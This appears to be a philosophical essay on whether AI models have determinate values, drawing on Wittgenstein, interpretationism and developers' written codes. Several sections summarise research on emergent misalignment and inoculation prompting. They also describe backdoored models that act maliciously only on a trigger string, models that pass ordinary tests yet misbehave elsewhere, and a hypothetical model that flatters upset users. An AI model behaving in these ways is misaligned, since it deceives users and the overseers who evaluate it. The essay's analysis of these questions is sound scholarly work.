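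According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), harmful training might shift the assistant towards a different character, or it might damage the model's ability to keep characters apart. The paper proposes training a model on harmful examples while preserving its responses when it plays other characters. If the assistant still becomes harmful, the shift can occur without the damage. A model that has moved from one stable character to another may have determinate values both before and after. If it can no longer keep its characters apart, there is less reason to think that any one set of values describes it.

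### Teaching a different lesson with the same answers

Tan and colleagues also changed what a model learned without changing the answers it trained on. They answered simple mathematics problems correctly, in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals even for unrelated questions. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example, and removed the instruction for the test. The model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

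The same method, which Tan and colleagues call *inoculation prompting*, reduced emergent misalignment. They put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before training examples of insecure code. When tested without that instruction, the model still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer malicious answers to other questions than a model trained without it. A longer instruction describing a model whose code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

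These results show that the answers in a training set don't determine what a model learns from them. Wittgenstein's pupil would be in the same situation if one teacher introduced the series 0, 2, 4, 6 with "add 2" and another with "add 2 up to 1000, then 4". But the introduction is also a sentence, so something has to determine how the pupil reacts to it. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first trained a smaller model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the explicit instruction about Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than the one about capitals. The names could work only because of the earlier training, just as a signpost guides only walkers who have learned to react to signposts.

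Inoculation may not remove a trait completely. Some prompts could still bring out malicious answers, and Tan and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to show the trait only in certain contexts. Such a model behaves well in ordinary tests but badly elsewhere, so it is a real example of the pattern in honest*. Researchers can also create the pattern deliberately by training a model to give malicious answers only when the user's message contains a particular string of symbols.

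Such a model has different dispositions from an honest one, so whether its behaviour fits honest* is an ordinary empirical question, though it may be hard to answer. Most of the deviant values that worry people about AI are of this kind. Even if we found the hidden disposition, we would still face the error problem, because we could describe the malicious answers either as what the model values or as a failure to act on better values.

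### Whether models have stable preferences

If a model has goals, we might expect its choices to be consistent. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tests this by asking models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. When choices are consistent enough, a *utility function* can describe them by giving preferred outcomes higher numbers. More capable models made more consistent choices, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models improve.

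Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell dispute this kind of evidence in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that the preferences models express on cultural questions depend heavily on how the question is presented. They also re-examined the comparisons of human lives from *Utility Engineering*, and argued that the results arose partly because the models had to choose one side. A model that is indifferent between two outcomes will still seem to have a preference if it has no option to express indifference.

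Unstable answers don't show that a model has no values, because people's answers are unstable too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people report about their own values. The important question is why a model's answers change. If it chooses whichever option comes first, its choices are no evidence that it prefers either outcome. But if it changes its answer only in close cases, it may have definite preferences in the rest.

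Even perfect consistency would not settle which values a model has. Someone who always chose the honest* option could be as consistent as someone who always chose the honest one. Fitting a utility function to a model's choices also assumes that the model chooses what it prefers, which rules out the anti-rational agent. This is reasonable, but it is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, and the choices don't establish it.

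### Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

According to *interpretationism*, to have a goal is to be a system whose behaviour makes the most sense if we ascribe that goal to it, so it is a mistake to look for a hidden fact behind such assumptions. Daniel Dennett, Donald Davidson and David Lewis all defended versions of this view. If a chess program moves its queen out of danger, blocks threats and wins games, Dennett would say that it wants to win, because ascribing that desire to it is the best way to predict its moves.

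*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) connects this tradition with research on neural networks. Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Davidson's interpreter knows only Karl's behaviour. Chalmers proposes a similar task for AI, working out a network's goals and its picture of the world from its weights, activity, history and environment. The ideal result would be a running log of the system's attitudes, with entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess".

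This approach has a good reply to Armstrong and Mindermann. Chalmers thinks the meanings of "belief" and "desire" probably include the idea that someone who wants a thing will do what they believe will bring it about. If so, the anti-rational agent isn't a rival hypothesis about what the model wants, because a system that always did the opposite of what it wanted wouldn't count as wanting it. Normative assumptions then help define what a goal is, rather than being guesses about a fact we can't observe.

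But requiring an agent to be rational doesn't rule out the goal of doing whatever it does, since an agent with that goal is perfectly rational. An interpretationist can answer that this goal explains nothing, because we have to know what the agent will do before we can state the goal. By contrast, "It wants to win at chess" lets us predict moves without working through the program. A critic can object that this depends on what is useful to interpreters like us, and that a cleverer being might not need to attribute goals at all. Chalmers accepts that the same behaviour can have several good explanations, but thinks that explaining it by goals gives us reasons and generalisations that a description of the algorithm would miss.

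Interpretationists disagree about how much indeterminacy is acceptable. Davidson compared rival interpretations to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where different numbers describe the same facts. The comparison works if the interpretations agree about everything that matters. It seems wrong for honesty and honest*, since a user would care a lot which one the model had. If the model would flatter users whenever they couldn't check its answers, an interpreter who knew this should choose honest*. If honest* differed from honesty only in situations the model could never face, an interpretationist could choose honesty because it is simpler, or accept, with little harm, that there is no fact about which one the model values.

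It is harder to say what a model values in intermediate cases. Suppose a model is honest in 97% of cases and flatters upset users in the rest. It may value honesty and sometimes fail, or it may value honesty except towards people who are upset. We can look for more evidence, such as whether it corrects itself when it reviews the conversation, or whether it advises other people to flatter upset friends. This evidence will sometimes favour one description and sometimes fit both equally well. For cases where a model gives no stable answer, Chalmers borrows Eric Schwitzgebel's idea of *in-between believing*, which describes people who neither quite believe something nor quite fail to believe it. Models might also have in-between values.

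Even if there is a fact about what a model's goals are, current methods may not reveal it. Chalmers points out that we can find the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a network without knowing whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we find a whole proposition, we still need to work out whether the network treats it as a goal, a prediction or a supposition. Methods that read information from a network's internal state work better for beliefs than for goals, and the reasoning models write out often misrepresents why they gave an answer.

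A common objection to interpretationism is that it ascribes mental states to too many things. DeVita raises this objection to using interpretationism for AI in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*. If a system has desires whenever ascribing them makes its behaviour easy to predict, even a thermostat may want the room to be warm. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for more than predictable behaviour, asking whether models have internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

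Chalmers tries to avoid the dispute. In later work he defines a *quasi-desire* as whatever an interpretationist would call a desire, without claiming that it is a real one. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that this is a stipulation rather than a theory of desire. A quasi-desire is enough for premise 1, which requires a state with definite conditions of satisfaction, not a mind. But renaming a state doesn't make its content more determinate, so something must still distinguish a quasi-desire to be honest from a quasi-desire to be honest*.

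We also need to know what has the goal. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users deal with a "virtual" entity that exists within a conversation and its memory, rather than with the weights. The same weights can produce a cautious doctor in one conversation and a villain in another. Either character could have fairly definite quasi-goals even if the weights as a whole had none. This would explain some of the instability in models' preferences, but developers who want to know whether their model values honesty would then have to examine a great many conversations.

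Interpretationism conflicts with premise 3, since a system's behaviour could make sense to an interpreter even if the system had never taken part in a practice. The sceptic can reply that the interpreter's words need determinate meanings too. If nothing settles whether the interpreter means *honest* or *honest\** by "honest", then ascribing honesty to a model doesn't settle which of the two the model has. This is a serious objection to interpretationism as a complete theory of meaning, but it applies to people's goals as much as to models'.

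### Written codes

Developers also try to specify a model's values in writing. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. The revised Spec's five main values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style and added a section on using context to understand what people want.

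Any document that tells a model how to behave faces Wittgenstein's regress of interpretations. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) suggests that the preamble should help when it is unclear how to apply the Spec. But a reader can misapply the preamble too, since it is also text. If a pupil told to add 2 writes 1004 after 1000, a preamble telling him to continue in the spirit of the earlier numbers would not help him.

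Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar provision. Where the constitution is unclear, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the document most coherent. Two interpretations might be equally coherent, and someone could also misunderstand "coherent". Elsewhere, though, Anthropic explains that it uses words like "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense. This is closer to Wittgenstein's own answer, since it relies on how people already use the words. It works for Claude only if Claude has learned that use from human writing, which premise 4 denies.

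The constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions, but it mostly favours judgment over strict rules, partly because of how training on rules might generalise. If Claude learned to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, it might come to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. The experiments on emergent misalignment make this worry reasonable, because they show that models can learn something much broader than the behaviour their developers trained.

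No document could end the regress, so it would be unfair to criticise the companies for failing to do so. On Wittgenstein's account, the regress ends in a trained way of reacting to rules, and companies do train their models to react to these documents in certain ways. People can also use a written code to judge a model's behaviour, whether or not the model follows the code.

No set of examples in a code can exclude every deviant value, but a good set can exclude the ones that training might actually produce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have "overdetermined answers" and don't show what to do in difficult cases. An example in which a model tells a user the truth about a dangerous mixture of medicines fits honesty, but it also fits caution and doing what the user wants. Teaching honesty only with such examples is like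 teaching addition only with numbers below 57. An example in which the honest answer disappoints the user and nobody could detect a lie would be more informative.

In *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment* (2024), José Antonio Pérez-Escobar and Deniz Sarikaya argue that Wittgenstein's account of what brings people into agreement about rules can guide developers when they choose training data or write fixed restrictions, and that some successful safety techniques already fit his account. For honesty, this might mean including examples from many activities in which honesty matters in different ways, such as medicine, fiction and playful teasing. This seems a sensible way to get models to apply rules as we do. It is less clear that it gives them determinate values, and data can't supply the human nature and upbringing that help people respond to training alike.

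Travis LaCroix argues in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) that robust alignment requires communication in natural language. He also treats the "values" of artificial systems as their objective functions, the quantities that training increases or reduces. An objective function is mathematically precise, but the trained model doesn't necessarily have the goal of increasing or reducing that quantity, just as a child who learned to share because she was praised for it doesn't necessarily share to get praise.

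LaCroix's point about communication is more promising. Examples and written codes inevitably leave some cases open, and people often settle them by talking. If an assistant gives a true but misleading answer, the user can object that it wasn't honest, and the assistant can ask whether the same applies to a tactful omission. Their conversation can settle what the user meant by honesty in a case nobody had considered, but it affects the assistant's values only if it changes what the assistant goes on to do.
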